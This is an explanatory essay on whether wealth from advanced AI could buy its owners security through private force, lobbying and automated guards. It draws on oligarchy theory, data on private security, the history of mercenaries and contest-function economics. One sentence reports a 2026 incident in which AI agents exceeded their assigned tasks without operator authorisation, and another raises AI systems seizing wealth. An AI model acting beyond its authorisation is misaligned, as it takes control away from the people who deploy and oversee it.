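# Whether wealth from advanced AI would buy its owners security, and whether that would lock in inequality

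## What does it take to hold on to wealth?

Advanced artificial intelligence could make its owners much richer than anyone is today, and it could also let machines do the work of soldiers, guards and police. This raises the questions of whether these owners could protect themselves and their property without relying on a government and its citizens, and whether their fortunes would then stay permanently out of everyone else's reach. Both questions involve a much older problem in political theory, which is how people keep what they own.

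### Property as an enforced claim

To own something is to have a claim that other people respect, or that somebody makes them respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Property and Ownership* (2004) illustrates this with Jennifer, who owns a steel factory and wants to close it. When her employees occupy the building to keep it running, she calls the police, who evict them at public expense. Private property lets Jennifer alone decide what happens to the factory, and the state enforces her decision.

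Adam Smith thought that great fortunes could not last without the state's protection. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he estimated that there were at least five hundred poor people for every very rich man, and concluded that only the magistrate's protection let the rich man "sleep a single night in security". Liberty Fund's *Adam Smith on Inequality Between the Rich and the Poor* reprints the passage. Smith also wrote that civil government, so far as it exists to secure property, exists "for the defence of the rich against the poor", and *The Protection of the Rich Against the Poor* (2021) starts from that line.

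The police whom Jennifer calls belong to a state, which the sociologist Max Weber defined in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) as a human community that successfully claims the monopoly of legitimate physical force within a territory. This is still the standard definition. Private guards are compatible with it, because Weber allows that other people may use force to the extent that the state permits it. He also argued that to keep this monopoly, a ruler needs weapons, supplies and a staff that obeys, partly because it thinks the ruler legitimate and partly because it fears losing its pay and honour.

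Dean Ball, who works on OpenAI's Strategic Futures team but was writing for himself, wrote in a 2026 essay that the money for owners' security has come from taxes on the wages and output of people who had to be willing to pay. An owner's security has therefore depended on a great many people who do not own the fortune and mostly do not know who does.

Modern fortunes are also vulnerable because they often consist of legal rights, which are hard to defend by force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes things a person can physically possess, such as a machine, from rights like company shares, bank balances and patents, which count as property on a broader view because one person can transfer them to another. An armed owner can hold a data centre but not a block of shares, since the shares are worth something to him only while courts and company managers treat him as their owner.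 Anyone who got rich through stock in an AI company and then broke with the legal system would quickly have to turn the stock into something he could defend.

### Owners with and without weapons

The political scientist Jeffrey Winters built a theory of politics on this dependence. *Oligarchy in the U.S.A.* defines an oligarch as a person, never a company, who has enough wealth to use it to defend or enlarge his own position. Oligarchs share an interest in wealth defence, though they may disagree about everything else. Wealth defence is Winters's term for everything owners do to keep what they have, from hiring guards and lawyers to using political influence.

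For most of history, the rich defended their wealth with arms. In *Oligarchy and Democracy* (The American Interest, 2011), Winters describes how they kept castles and militias, and had to spend more on both with every great increase in their wealth. Under the modern state, owners gave up their weapons and submitted, at least in theory, to the same law as everyone else. In return, the state turned their claims into property rights that held against the poor, other rich people and the state itself. Where a state fails to protect property, Winters notes, wealthy people re-arm or hire militias again.

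*Oligarchy* (Winters, 2011) sorts oligarchies into four types. According to a review in La Vie des idées, they differ in whether owners can use violence themselves and in whether collective institutions or personal rule hold the system together.

| Type | Who supplies the force | Who governs | Examples in Winters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warring | Each owner separately | Each owner, in his own domain | Lords of medieval Europe |
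| Ruling | Owners together, with at least partial disarmament | Owners as a group | Ancient Athens and Rome |
| Sultanistic | One oligarch who overpowers the rest | That oligarch, through fear and rewards | Indonesia under Suharto, the Philippines under Marcos |
| Civil | An armed, impersonal state | Officials, under law | The United States, Singapore |

The last two types are easy to confuse because most owners in both are effectively unarmed. *Sultanistic Oligarchies* (2012) describes a type in which a single powerful man protects owners, rather than law-bound institutions. In the civil type, as Winters describes it in *Civil Oligarchies* (2012), only the state uses coercion, and impersonal bureaucratic institutions govern the state. An owner under a strongman can be safe for decades but has no recourse if the strongman changes his mind.

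Winters (2012), in *Ruling Oligarchies*, distinguishes threats from the have-nots below, from other oligarchs alongside, and from a ruler or state above. An owner who bought a force of armed robots would be moving from the civil type of oligarchy back towards the warring type. The robots might well stop a crowd, but other owners could buy robots too, and the state could still threaten the owner.

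The reviewer in La Vie des idées objects that Winters assumes, without proving it, that warlords and chiefs mainly wanted to defend their wealth, when many may have gathered wealth in order to stay in power. He also asks what an unequal society would have to look like for Winters not to call it an oligarchy. Both objections seem fair. But the question about AI depends only on the weaker claim that whoever supplies the force has a hold over the person who relies on it, and this claim doesn't depend on what motivated Danish chieftains.

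### Four things that people call security

Security can mean several things to a rich person. Bodily safety means that nobody kills, kidnaps or injures the owner or the owner's family. Protection from theft and hacking covers money in accounts, company secrets and the files that make up an AI model, which a thief can copy while leaving the original in place. Defence against armed attack involves armies, militias and drones. Safety from lawful taking means that the state does not take the owner's wealth through a tax or a seizure that its courts uphold.

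Money buys these at very different rates, and two episodes from 2026 mark the extremes.

According to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), drones directly struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates around the start of March, and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon warned customers to expect a prolonged recovery. Few private owners have more money than Amazon, yet it could not protect its buildings from drones.

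In November, California voted on Proposition 40, a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion. WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* reported that 52% of voters rejected it, after opponents raised more than $333 million and outspent supporters by ten to one. Voters also narrowly approved a ban on future state taxes on people's financial assets, which only another popular vote can lift. About 80 donors supplied the $333 million, according to Ynet's *The 'Avengers' won*, including Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who gave $102 million. A 5% tax on his fortune of about $260 billion would come to $13 billion, more than 100 times his donation, but Brin had moved to Nevada before the date that determined who would owe the tax. CBS News' *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire wealth tax* cites a Stanford University study estimating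 that he and other departing billionaires had put about $540 billion, or 30% of the state's billionaire wealth, beyond the tax's reach.

The donors' spending may not have decided the result, since the governor and the state's medical and teachers' associations also opposed the tax, and the same voters agreed to extend a higher tax on incomes above roughly $371,000. Still, the tax's wealthy opponents had two good defences, persuading voters and leaving the state, and could afford both. Neither defence would have helped Amazon in Bahrain, and a private army could not have stopped the tax except by rebellion.

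For an unarmed owner in a working state, the threat that matters most is having wealth taken lawfully. Asked about this in FORO's *Beyond Elites* (2025), Winters pointed to progressive taxation, and the American record gives him some support. The top rate of income tax rose from 7% in 1915 to 77% in 1918. By 1921, he writes in The American Interest, people with incomes above $1 million were filing returns at a tenth of their 1916 rate. Congress cut their taxes three times in the next few years, and they went back to filing. Today the resistance is more professional. Winters describes law firms that sell written opinions, for up to $3 million each, to justify not paying a tax. *Democracy's terrible secret*, Prospect's review of his later book *The Blind Spot*, gives a 99.95% chance that the American tax authority will find nothing wrong when it examines a very large partnership, one favoured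 structure.

### What AI would change

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do nearly all the work humans now do for pay. Some writers count only work at a computer, but *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026), by two researchers at the institute Epoch AI, includes full robotics. The difference matters a great deal for protecting wealth, because software alone can monitor a camera but cannot physically stop an intruder. Training and running AI systems takes compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity used for the calculations.

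Capital means assets that produce income, such as factories, land, shares in them, and compute. The capital share is the part of total income that goes to the owners of capital rather than to workers. AI could raise it, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an economy earns 100 a year, with 60 going to workers and 40 to owners, so the capital share is 40%. If owners then install AI systems that double output to 200 while total wages stay at 60, owners receive 140 and the capital share rises to 70%, even though no worker earns less. If the AI systems also replace most workers and total wages fall to 20, with output still at 200, the capital share reaches 90%.

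None of this has to happen, because work that only people can do might become scarce and expensive, and wages would then rise along with output. But Trammell and Ho think that the capital share may rise greatly even if many well-paid jobs remain, and that inequality would tend to rise with it, because nearly everyone has some labour to sell while a great many people own almost no capital.

The other change concerns force. Ball expects that states may soon project force without cooperative soldiers or police officers, and may draw their revenue from data centres instead of from people's work. He worries that a government would then no longer need its citizens. Trammell and Ho raise the possibility that, in a world of self-replicating autonomous drones, the wealthiest could easily turn their resources into undue political or economic influence, without depending on the government. But states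 could use the same technology, so a person rich enough to replace his guards with machines may face a state that has replaced its army with many more of them. Economists study how far extra spending would settle such a contest using contest functions, formulas that calculate each side's chance of winning from what both sides spend on force.

### Two claims, and four ways it could go

The argument that AI wealth would lock in inequality combines the claim that this wealth buys its owners security with the claim that their security keeps wealth unequal. Either claim can be false while the other is true.

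Wealthy Americans lost ground in the middle of the twentieth century even though the state protected their property from robbery throughout. By 1955, on the figures Winters gives in The American Interest, the real incomes of the richest 0.1% of families were 20% lower than in 1915–20, while average working-class incomes had doubled since about 1920. A financial crash, the New Deal and high taxes were enough to cause this. The gap widened again after 1970, and by 2007 the top 0.1% had around six times the real income of 1920. Knowing that a fortune is safe from robbery therefore tells us rather little about how large it will be fifty years later.

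Money could equally fail to buy safety, because the automated guards disobey or the only supplier of chips refuses to sell, even if any fortune that stayed safe would keep growing forever. Insecurity among the rich does not by itself make a society equal, since wealth can pass from one rich owner to another, as it did when one medieval lord took another's castle. Inequality is best called locked in only when it has become very hard to reverse, which requires more than lasting a long time.

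There are four broad possible outcomes. Owners might buy enough force to escape any government's control and entrench themselves. Governments might keep control, because they start with the armies and the courts and can automate as fast as anyone. Owners might lose their wealth to newer rivals or to the AI systems themselves. Ball has taken the danger from AI systems more seriously since the Hugging Face incident of 2026, in which AI agents went beyond their assigned tasks without their operators' authorisation. Or public institutions might keep wealth shared. Trammell and Ho point out that rich countries already share it with the elderly and many others whose labour the market hardly values.

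## How much protection can the rich buy today?

Rich people already buy plenty of protection without AI, and most of it is ordinary and fairly cheap. They usually hire a guard for a gate, a warehouse or a shop. The Small Arms Survey, a research institute in Geneva, estimated in 2011 that private companies employed about 20 million guards in the 70 countries it studied, nearly twice the number of police officers there.

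### Guards, police and bodyguards

South Africa is an extreme case, and its records are unusually good because guards must register with a state regulator. At the end of 2022 the country had 586,042 working guards, four for every police officer, according to BusinessTech's *Private security guards outnumber police 4 to 1 in South Africa* (2023). A parliamentary report published by the Parliamentary Monitoring Group counted 577,444 the following March, working for 15,113 companies. The regulator said that a shortage of police resources had drawn these companies into work normally done by the police. Security Africa Magazine's *Private security in South Africa now outnumbers nation's police force* adds that the regulator found several cases of companies using official powers they did not have. The state also seems to supervise this large force badly. In May 2026 a committee of the Parliament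 of South Africa (2026) criticised the regulator's weak governance and noted that it had no properly constituted council.

The United States had about 1.24 million security guards in May 2024, according to *Security Guards salary* (2026), a web page that republishes official wage data. State and local police forces have 700,000 to 800,000 sworn officers, depending on the count. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of guards to change little by 2034. Most states require guards to be licensed, especially if they carry a gun. The United Kingdom has licensed guards since 2004, and more than 400,000 people there hold a licence, compared with roughly 170,000 police officers.

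These head counts overstate private strength, since most guards are unarmed and work for shops, offices and governments rather than billionaires. The Small Arms Survey estimated that private security companies worldwide held between 1.7 and 3.7 million firearms, compared with about 26 million for police forces and 200 million for armies.

Bodyguards for technology executives are a small and expensive part of this industry. Listed American companies disclose what they pay for them in their annual proxy statements to shareholders. Meta (2026) reported spending about $8.5 million in 2025 to guard Mark Zuckerberg at home and on personal trips, plus a $14 million allowance for his and his family's security. The often-quoted total of $25.1 million also includes about $2.5 million for private flights. Fortune (2026) values Zuckerberg's stake in Meta at roughly $230 billion, so a year of protection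 costs about a hundredth of one percent of it.

Other companies spend much less. In 2024 Alphabet paid $6.8 million to protect Sundar Pichai and Apple paid $1.4 million to protect Tim Cook, according to Fortune (2025). Tesla disclosed only $500,000 for Elon Musk, but he has his own security companies, so this leaves out most of what he spends. Fast Company Middle East counted just over $45 million for ten large technology firms together. The threats seem to depend more on fame than on rank. Meta, for example, spent around $1 million on personal security for its chief operating officer in 2025 but only about $35,000 for its chief financial officer.

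Zuckerberg could afford far more. One percent of his stake each year, or $2.3 billion, would pay about 60,000 guards the American median wage of $38,370, not counting equipment and management. New York City's police department has roughly 34,000 officers. No American billionaire keeps a force near that size. Zuckerberg would gain little from one while the police come when he calls, and the law would treat it as a private army.

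### Guard labour

The economists Samuel Bowles and Arjun Jayadev have tried to measure how much of a country's work is guard labour, their term for work that protects property and enforces rules. Their narrower count includes private guards, police officers, soldiers, court and prison staff, civilian employees of the military and weapons makers. In a 2014 essay they put the American total at 5.2 million in 2011, of whom about a million were private guards. According to an excerpt on The Society Pages, that count left out doormen and the makers of gates, locks and security equipment. Their broader definition adds prisoners and supervisors who discipline other workers.

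Counting supervisors as guards follows from a theory of employment. An employer can buy a worker's time by contract but cannot be sure of the worker's effort, so he pays a supervisor to watch and to threaten dismissal. On this view, a supervisor protects the owner's claim to what the workers produce much as a guard protects a warehouse.

The estimate depends heavily on the definition. The 5.2 million people in the narrower count made up between 3 and 4% of the American labour force, while the broader definition gave about one worker in four in the early 2000s. *The Rise of Guard Labor in the United States* (Petach and Wilson, 2024) instead counts occupations devoted to getting work out of other people, and finds that their share of the labour force rose from 19.5% in 1950 to 29.4% in 2017. Bowles and Jayadev's estimates of the long-run trend also vary. The Santa Fe Institute, where Bowles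 is a professor, quotes them as saying in 2014 that the share had risen fivefold since 1890, whereas their 2007 article gave a fourfold rise. The upward trend is clear enough, but the exact figures are unreliable.

Guard labour also tends to be higher where incomes are less equal. In Bowles and Jayadev's comparison of 16 countries in 2000, described in Pacific Standard's *Security Guards Outnumber High School Teachers in the United States*, the United States had both the most inequality and the most protective service workers per 10,000 workers. They also found that the share of workers employed in security was twice as high in unequal US states such as New York and Louisiana as in more equal ones such as Idaho and New Hampshire.

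Inequality may lead the rich to hire guards because they have more to lose, and perhaps more reason to fear their neighbours. But low pay at the bottom also makes guards cheap, so the same inequality could raise their number without anyone being more afraid. In the United States, the median wage for a guard is 22.5% below the median for all jobs. Guards could also increase inequality, if close supervision holds down wages or well-protected owners can refuse to share. Or something else may drive both. Bowles and Jayadev found more guard labour in countries with more political conflict and less legitimate governments, and New York differs from Idaho in many ways besides the distribution of income. A comparison of 16 countries in a single year cannot separate these explanations.

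For an owner who wants independence from the state, the make-up of the total matters more than the correlation. Private guards were only about a fifth of the narrower American count. Most of the rest worked for the government or made weapons that it bought.

### Hiring an army

Private military companies sell armed force or military services. In *Corporate Warriors* (2003), Peter Singer sorted them by how close they come to the fighting. Some fight or command troops in battle, others train and advise an army, and many more only supply it, maintain its equipment or build its bases. An owner who wanted protection from an armed attack would need one of the few that fight.

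Executive Outcomes was such a firm. Eeben Barlow, a former South African army officer, founded it in 1989 and recruited from the special units the army was disbanding as apartheid ended. Early in 1993 it worked for oil companies that wanted to recover their equipment at Soyo, an Angolan port held by the rebel movement UNITA. Fewer than a hundred of its men helped retake the port, but UNITA captured it again after they left. The Angolan government then hired the company for about $40 million a year to train its soldiers, fly its aircraft and fight alongside them. UNITA signed a peace agreement in November 1994, after losing important diamond fields. Executive Outcomes left about a year later under American pressure, and the war resumed in 1998.

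The company's second large contract was in Sierra Leone, where rebels of the Revolutionary United Front were approaching the capital in 1995. The military government hired a few hundred of the company's men, who brought helicopter gunships and worked with the national army and local militias. They drove the rebels back from the capital within weeks and then retook the Kono diamond fields. The contract is usually estimated at $35 million for 21 months, though the government never paid all of it. Even doubled to account for inflation, that is little more than Zuckerberg's personal security costs over three years.

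So a few hundred professionals could change the course of a civil war for an amount that many rich people could afford today. But a government had invited them, its army helped them, and the rebels they fought were poorly trained. The oil companies at Soyo wanted only their equipment back, and their victory lasted only as long as the hired soldiers stayed. Sierra Leone's government had the same problem. In a peace deal in November 1996, it agreed to send Executive Outcomes away. The company left in early 1997, and in May the country's own soldiers overthrew the president and invited the rebels into the capital.

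The company's defenders argue that it brought security to Sierra Leone for less money than anyone else would have, and that the country collapsed because the company left. Critics reply that a government that depends on rented soldiers has no reason to fix its own army, and that paying those soldiers in mining revenue gives away the wealth they came to protect. Both sides may be right. The company sold skill and equipment for a limited time, but it could not supply a loyal army or a government that people accepted. Hired soldiers may also disobey, as Russia's Wagner Group did in 2023 when it mutinied against the state that paid it.

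### The law on private armies

Governments permit private force only within narrow limits. In 1998 South Africa passed a law that banned mercenary activity and required official approval for military work abroad. Executive Outcomes closed at the start of 1999. Five years later, Zimbabwe's authorities arrested Simon Mann, a former British officer with ties to Executive Outcomes, and about 70 men on their way to overthrow the government of oil-rich Equatorial Guinea. The plotters had money and trained men, but their plane had to land in another country on the way, which exposed them to arrest. Mark Thatcher, the rich son of the former British prime minister, later pleaded guilty in South Africa to helping finance a helicopter in breach of the 1998 law, and paid a fine of 3 million rand.

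Every American state forbids private armies in some form. The Supreme Court upheld one such ban in *Presser v. Illinois* (1886), after Herman Presser led about 400 armed members of a German workers' society through Chicago without a licence. Federal law has barred civilians from buying newly made machine guns since 1986, and a 2018 law forbids flying an armed drone without the aviation regulator's permission. A guard company can be large, or it can carry handguns and rifles, but it cannot lawfully become a force that could resist the National Guard.

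International law limits private armies much less than national law does. A United Nations convention of 1989 bans the recruitment and use of mercenaries, but it defines a mercenary so narrowly that most companies could avoid it with competent legal advice, and none of the five permanent members of the Security Council has joined. The Montreux Document of 2008 sets out how states should supervise private military companies, but it restates existing duties and creates no new ones. National limits are only as strong as the state that enforces them. An owner who wanted a private army would find it easier to raise one in a poor country with a weak government than in California, but most of his wealth would probably be in California or in shares that depend on American courts.

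### Influence over the state that already protects them

In a country with working courts, an owner gets better value from influencing the government than from replacing its police. Lawyers do part of this work through the tax opinions and partnerships that Winters describes, and lobbyists do another part. Fortune reported in April 2026 that an advocacy group estimated the largest technology companies spent $226,000 a day lobbying Congress, or about $82 million a year. Meta alone had revenue of $201 billion in 2025.

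Campaign money has grown fastest. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court removed most limits on political spending by companies and rich individuals, as long as they act independently of the candidates. Most of the largest gifts now go to super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts under the same condition.

Estimates of the billionaires' share depend on which people are included. Americans for Tax Fairness' *Billionaires Buying Elections* (2025) counted $2.6 billion from the 100 billionaire families that gave most in 2024. The group campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, but two newspapers found a similar trend. The New York Times, quoted in Political Wire (2026), counted more than $3 billion from 300 billionaires and their immediate families. The Washington Post tracked the 100 richest Americans, including those who gave little, in an analysis carried by the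 Star Tribune as *How billionaires took over American politics*.

| Who compiled the figure | Whose money | Share of federal election money in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| New York Times, quoted by Political Wire | 300 billionaires and their immediate families | 19% of contributions |
| Americans for Tax Fairness | The 100 billionaire families that gave most | One dollar in six |
| Washington Post, in the Star Tribune | The 100 richest Americans | About 7.5% of election costs |

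The Times put billionaires' share of contributions at 0.3% before the 2010 decision, and the Post put the share paid by the richest hundred at about a quarter of one percent in 2000. The growing number of billionaires explains only a little of the increase since then. The economist Paul Krugman points out that their number rose by 85% between 2010 and 2023, while their share of contributions rose by 1,700%.

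The spending continued in the 2026 midterm elections, on which about 170 billionaire families had spent over $1.7 billion by 28 August, or 0.04% of their combined wealth (Welch, *Billionaires Buying Elections*, 2026). Musk alone had spent nearly $446 million by election day, out of a projected total of $11.9 billion for all federal races, according to Common Dreams' *As Americans Head to the Polls, Here Are the Billionaires* (2026). The families of the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $149 million, including major gifts to Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI regulation (Common Dreams, *172 Billionaire Families Have Spent Record $1.7 Billion on 2026 Midterms*, 2026).

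Krugman uses an invented example to explain why larger fortunes might lead to more of this spending. Suppose that $1 billion of political influence raises its buyer's wealth by 1%. A person with $30 billion gains $300 million, for a net loss of $700 million. A person with $300 billion gains $3 billion, for a net profit of $2 billion. The purchase breaks even at a fortune of $100 billion, so it would have lost money for the rich of the past but is profitable for the very richest today. If AI made a few people several times richer still, the argument would apply to them more strongly.

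The example assumes that each buyer acts alone, but a tax cut helps every rich person, including those who paid nothing towards it, so each has a reason to let the others pay. The campaign against California's Proposition 40 faced this problem. About two dozen of the tax's opponents or their representatives spoke every Tuesday for months and pressed each other to give more, according to Ynet. Many gave shares instead of cash, which spared them the tax on selling the shares first. Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026) reports that billionaires spent $378 million to defeat the measure, which is less than half a cent for each dollar of the $100 billion its sponsors expected it to raise.

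Such spending does not guarantee a result. Donors often support candidates who were going to win anyway, and a campaign with a popular case attracts both money and votes. The 2026 elections went badly for many of the largest donors. Common Dreams' *'Oligarchy Is on the Ballot'* (2026) cites an analysis by the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute, which found that reliably Republican donors among the top 40 gave more than three times as much as reliably Democratic ones. Yet WFTV reported major wins for Democrats across the country. Voters in Washington State upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and voters in Colorado adopted higher rates for high earners.

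The taxes that passed were on income, though, and the one that failed was on wealth. The difference matters a lot to the owner of a very large company. Zuckerberg takes a salary of $1 a year, and an income tax applies to his shares only when he sells some or they pay a dividend. A wealth tax applies whether or not he sells. The rich lost several votes in 2026 but won the one that threatened their fortunes directly. That victory may not last, since the union behind Proposition 40 says it may try again in 2028.

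### What owners still get from the public

Money buys good physical protection today, at least against lone attackers and small gangs, and a billionaire can pay for it with a tiny fraction of his fortune. But bodyguards still rely on police and prisons, without which they would have to stop the same attacker again and again. Brian Thompson, the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had no guard with him when a gunman killed him on a Manhattan street in December 2024. Better protection might have saved him, but the police searched for a suspect and the state handled the prosecution, and no security company has the legal power to do either.

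Money also protects well against lawful taking, through persuasion and legal skill, though owners can still lose. This protection works only while officials obey the law. An owner who wins a tax case still needs the tax authority to respect the judgment. Protection against theft of goods or bank balances depends partly on institutions too. Guards and locks prevent much of it, but recovering what thieves take requires courts and banks, and defence against hackers relies on different suppliers and has different weaknesses.

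Private money buys the least protection against armed attack. Guards cannot stop drones like those that hit Amazon's data centres, and American law would not let a company prepare its own defence against them. Since 2004 a private person who possesses an anti-aircraft missile has faced at least 25 years in prison, and private companies generally may not jam or shoot down a drone, even over their own buildings. Even the richest American therefore depends on the air force for protection from such attacks, as everyone else does.

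## How much force does a fortune buy when others can arm too?

An American owner cannot legally raise an army today, and has little reason to while the police come when called. Even if a weaker state and capable machines changed both facts, the owner would still have to outdo everyone else who could buy the same machines. Economists study such rivalries in the economics of conflict, which treats taking other people's goods and defending one's own as work that uses up resources, as farming does. According to *Economics of Conflict* (Garfinkel and Skaperdas, 2006), Trygve Haavelmo modelled the choice between producing and taking as early as 1954, but hardly anyone followed him until Jack Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman took up the subject decades later.

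### From spending to winning

The field's basic tool is the contest function, and its most common version is:

p1 = F1^m / (F1^m + F2^m)

F1 and F2 are the amounts the two sides put into fighting. p1 is the first side's chance of winning the whole prize, or its share if the sides divide the prize instead of fighting over it. The exponent m, which must be above zero, is the decisiveness of the contest, meaning how strongly an advantage in spending becomes an advantage in results.

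If an owner spends 100 on force and a rival spends 10, the rival's chance of winning depends on m. If m is 1, the chance is 10 / (10 + 100), or about 9%. If m is 0.5, the formula uses square roots, and the chance rises to 3.16 / (3.16 + 10), or 24%. If m is 2, it uses squares, and the chance falls to 100 / (100 + 10,000), or 1%.

When m is low, luck, error and surprise matter a great deal in a fight. As m grows without limit, the larger force becomes certain to win. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that the standard equations of military combat assume this certainty.

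In this formula, only the ratio of the two budgets matters. If a boom multiplied every AI owner's fortune by ten, each would be as exposed to the others as before.

The formula also implies that a side with no weapons loses everything to an opponent with almost none. Hirshleifer thought this unrealistic when people can hide, information is poor or the winner gets tired, so he proposed a version based on the difference between the two budgets instead of their ratio. In that version, giving in can make sense. In one of his examples, a side that values the prize at 400 spends about 66 on the contest, while a side that values it at 100 spends nothing and still expects to get about 7% of the prize. A rich person with money in several countries is a bit like the second side, since an attacker would have trouble finding all the money.

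### Why the poorer side fights harder

The budgets have been fixed so far, but in *The Paradox of Power* (Hirshleifer, 1991) the two sides choose them. Each side starts with resources, R1 or R2, and divides them between fighting and producing. In the simplest version, total output is the sum of what the two sides produce, so neither needs the other's work, which suits a fully automated economy. All output goes into a common pool, as Heley (2022) notes in restating the equations, and the contest function divides the pool. Each side chooses the split between fighting and producing that gives it the most income, taking the other's choice as given.

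A side that moves one unit from producing to fighting gains a larger share of the pool but makes the pool one unit smaller. If I is the size of the pool, the first side's gain, found by calculus, is m × p1 × p2 × I / F1. Its loss is p1, because it would have kept only that share of the missing unit. It should keep arming until gain and loss are equal, which happens when F1 = m × p2 × I. By the same reasoning, the other side stops at F2 = m × p1 × I.

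Dividing one result by the other gives F1/F2 = p2/p1. If the first side spent more on fighting, F1/F2 would be above 1. But that side would also get the larger share, so p2/p1 would be below 1. The equation can hold only if both sides spend the same amount, in which case each gets half of the pool, however unequal they were at the start.

With resources of 60 and 40 and an m of 1, for example, each side puts 25 into fighting. They produce 35 and 15 with the rest, and each ends up with 25. Without fighting, they would have had 60 and 40. The poorer side puts well over half of its resources into fighting and the richer side less than half, because most of what there is to take belongs to the richer side.

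This equality holds only up to a certain resource ratio, because the poorer side cannot spend more than it has. Garfinkel and Skaperdas's condition for this limit works out to a ratio of (2 + m)/m, which is 5 to 1 if m is 0.5, 3 to 1 if m is 1, and 2 to 1 if m is 2.

A split of 90 to 10 exceeds all of these limits. The poorer side puts all 10 into fighting and produces nothing, so the pool is whatever the richer side produces. The richer side's best choice solves F1 = m × p2 × (90 − F1). When m is 1, this becomes F1² + 20 × F1 = 900, so F1 is 21.6. The table shows the result for several values of m, rounded to whole numbers.

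| Decisiveness (m) | Richer side spends on fighting | Richer side's share of the pool | Richer side's income | Poorer side's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16 | 56% | 41 | 32 |
| 1 | 22 | 68% | 47 | 22 |
| 2 | 22 | 83% | 56 | 11 |
| 3 | 21 | 90% | 62 | 7 |
| 4 | 19 | 93% | 66 | 5 |

The richer side starts with 90% of the resources and keeps that share only if m, the decisiveness of conflict, is about 3 or more. Hirshleifer is describing this threshold when he writes that the rich gain ground only in sufficiently decisive conflicts. He thought the paradox of power helps explain why politics so often moves money from the rich to the poor.

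The richer side's income also falls in every row, from the 90 it could have had in peace to 66 at best. If a state protected its property and taxed its income at 25%, the richer side would keep 67.5. So even in a very decisive contest, an owner with nine times his rival's resources would do slightly better to pay that tax than to defend himself. If m were 1, he would be better off accepting a tax of up to 48%.

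*Do the Rich Get Richer and the Poor Poorer?* (Durham, Hirshleifer and Smith, 1998) tested the model on 279 people in 24 experiments. Subjects mostly fought as much as the model predicts for self-interested players, though they drifted somewhat towards cooperation, especially when they kept the same partner. The gap between richer and poorer players narrowed under some of the rules tested. These results are decent evidence that people respond to these incentives, although the subjects did not face the risk of death that comes with real fighting.

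### Where the model is too simple

The largest omission is a state that enforces property rights. Garfinkel and Skaperdas describe the two sides as answering to no higher authority, like sovereign countries, so that every agreement between them rests on the threat of force. This describes an owner in a collapsed state fairly well, but it is a poor description of an owner in California, for whom the formula applies mainly to lawful contests such as lawsuits and election campaigns.

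The basic formula also gives attackers and defenders equal odds when they spend the same amount. Defenders usually have an advantage, which economists represent by adding a weight to the formula. If a defender would win three times out of four with equal spending, at an m of 1 an attacker has to spend three times as much as the defender to reach even odds. A fortified estate far from any city might have that advantage, but a company with offices and data centres in twenty countries probably would not.

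A productivity advantage can hurt the side that has it. Garfinkel and Skaperdas show that the more productive side tends to arm less, because it gives up more output for each unit of resources it puts into weapons. If two sides have equal resources, one is four times as productive, and m is 1, the productive side buys half as many weapons as the other and ends up with a third of the pool. An AI owner whose data centres earn a lot from customers would have the same incentive to underspend on defence. The incentive would disappear if the owner's machines were also four times as productive at making weapons, because in the model that is equivalent to being four times as rich.

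A rich owner also has more than one possible enemy. Suppose he spends 100 on force and nine others spend 10 each. At an m of 1, his share is 100 out of 190, or 53%, compared with 91% against only one of them. At an m of 2, he would keep about 92% against all nine if they fought separately, but only 55% if they pooled their money. Whether his enemies can cooperate may therefore matter as much as how rich he is.

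The result that both sides end up with exactly equal incomes depends on a simple additive model of production. Garfinkel and Skaperdas warn that it need not hold when extra resources add less and less output, or when the two sides' work is complementary. A weaker form of the paradox, in which fighting narrows the gap without closing it, seems safer to rely on.

Nobody has a good figure for m. Garfinkel and Skaperdas wrote in 2006 that they knew of no empirical estimates for armed conflict, and *Contest Functions*, a later survey by Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, discusses at length why such estimates are difficult to make. California's vote on Proposition 40 illustrates one difficulty. If the opponents' ten-to-one spending advantage alone had produced their 52% of the vote, m would have been about 0.03. That low figure mostly reflects the other reasons voters had for their choice.

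### What drones cost to send and to stop

The war in Ukraine is the best-documented recent case of a poorer side putting a larger share of its resources into fighting. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, or SIPRI (2026), estimates that Russia spent $190 billion on its military in 2025, or 7.5% of its national income, and that Ukraine spent $84.1 billion, or 40%. These figures imply that Russia's economy is about twelve times as large as Ukraine's, but its military budget is only a little over twice as large. According to Just Security, a law and policy journal, Ukraine also makes six to nine times as many drones per working-age person as Russia does. Ukraine, unlike Russia, is fighting for its existence, so it would probably make the greater effort even if Hirshleifer's model were wrong. Ukraine also receives foreign aid, some of which SIPRI counts in the donors' budgets.

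Russia's main cheap weapon is the Shahed, an Iranian-designed drone that flies hundreds of kilometres and explodes on its target. Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026) puts the cost of each drone at as little as $35,000, while a Patriot missile that can shoot one down costs over $3 million. A defender who relies on Patriots pays about 85 times as much as the attacker. American forces and their Gulf allies faced the same problem in the 2026 war with Iran, according to Fox News' *Iranian drone attacks strain US air defenses as Ukraine pitches low-cost interceptors*.

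Ukraine responded with small interceptor drones that cost $3,000 to $5,000 each. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy has claimed a success rate above 60%, which would put the cost of downing one Shahed at roughly $5,000 to $8,000. Military Times' figures for February 2026 suggest a lower rate, with about 6,300 interceptor flights and just over 1,500 Russian drones destroyed, or about one for every four flights. Even if every flight used up an interceptor, the cost per drone destroyed would be $13,000 to $21,000, not counting radar and crews. That is still less than the price of a Shahed, so within a few years the cost advantage had moved from the attacker to the defender.

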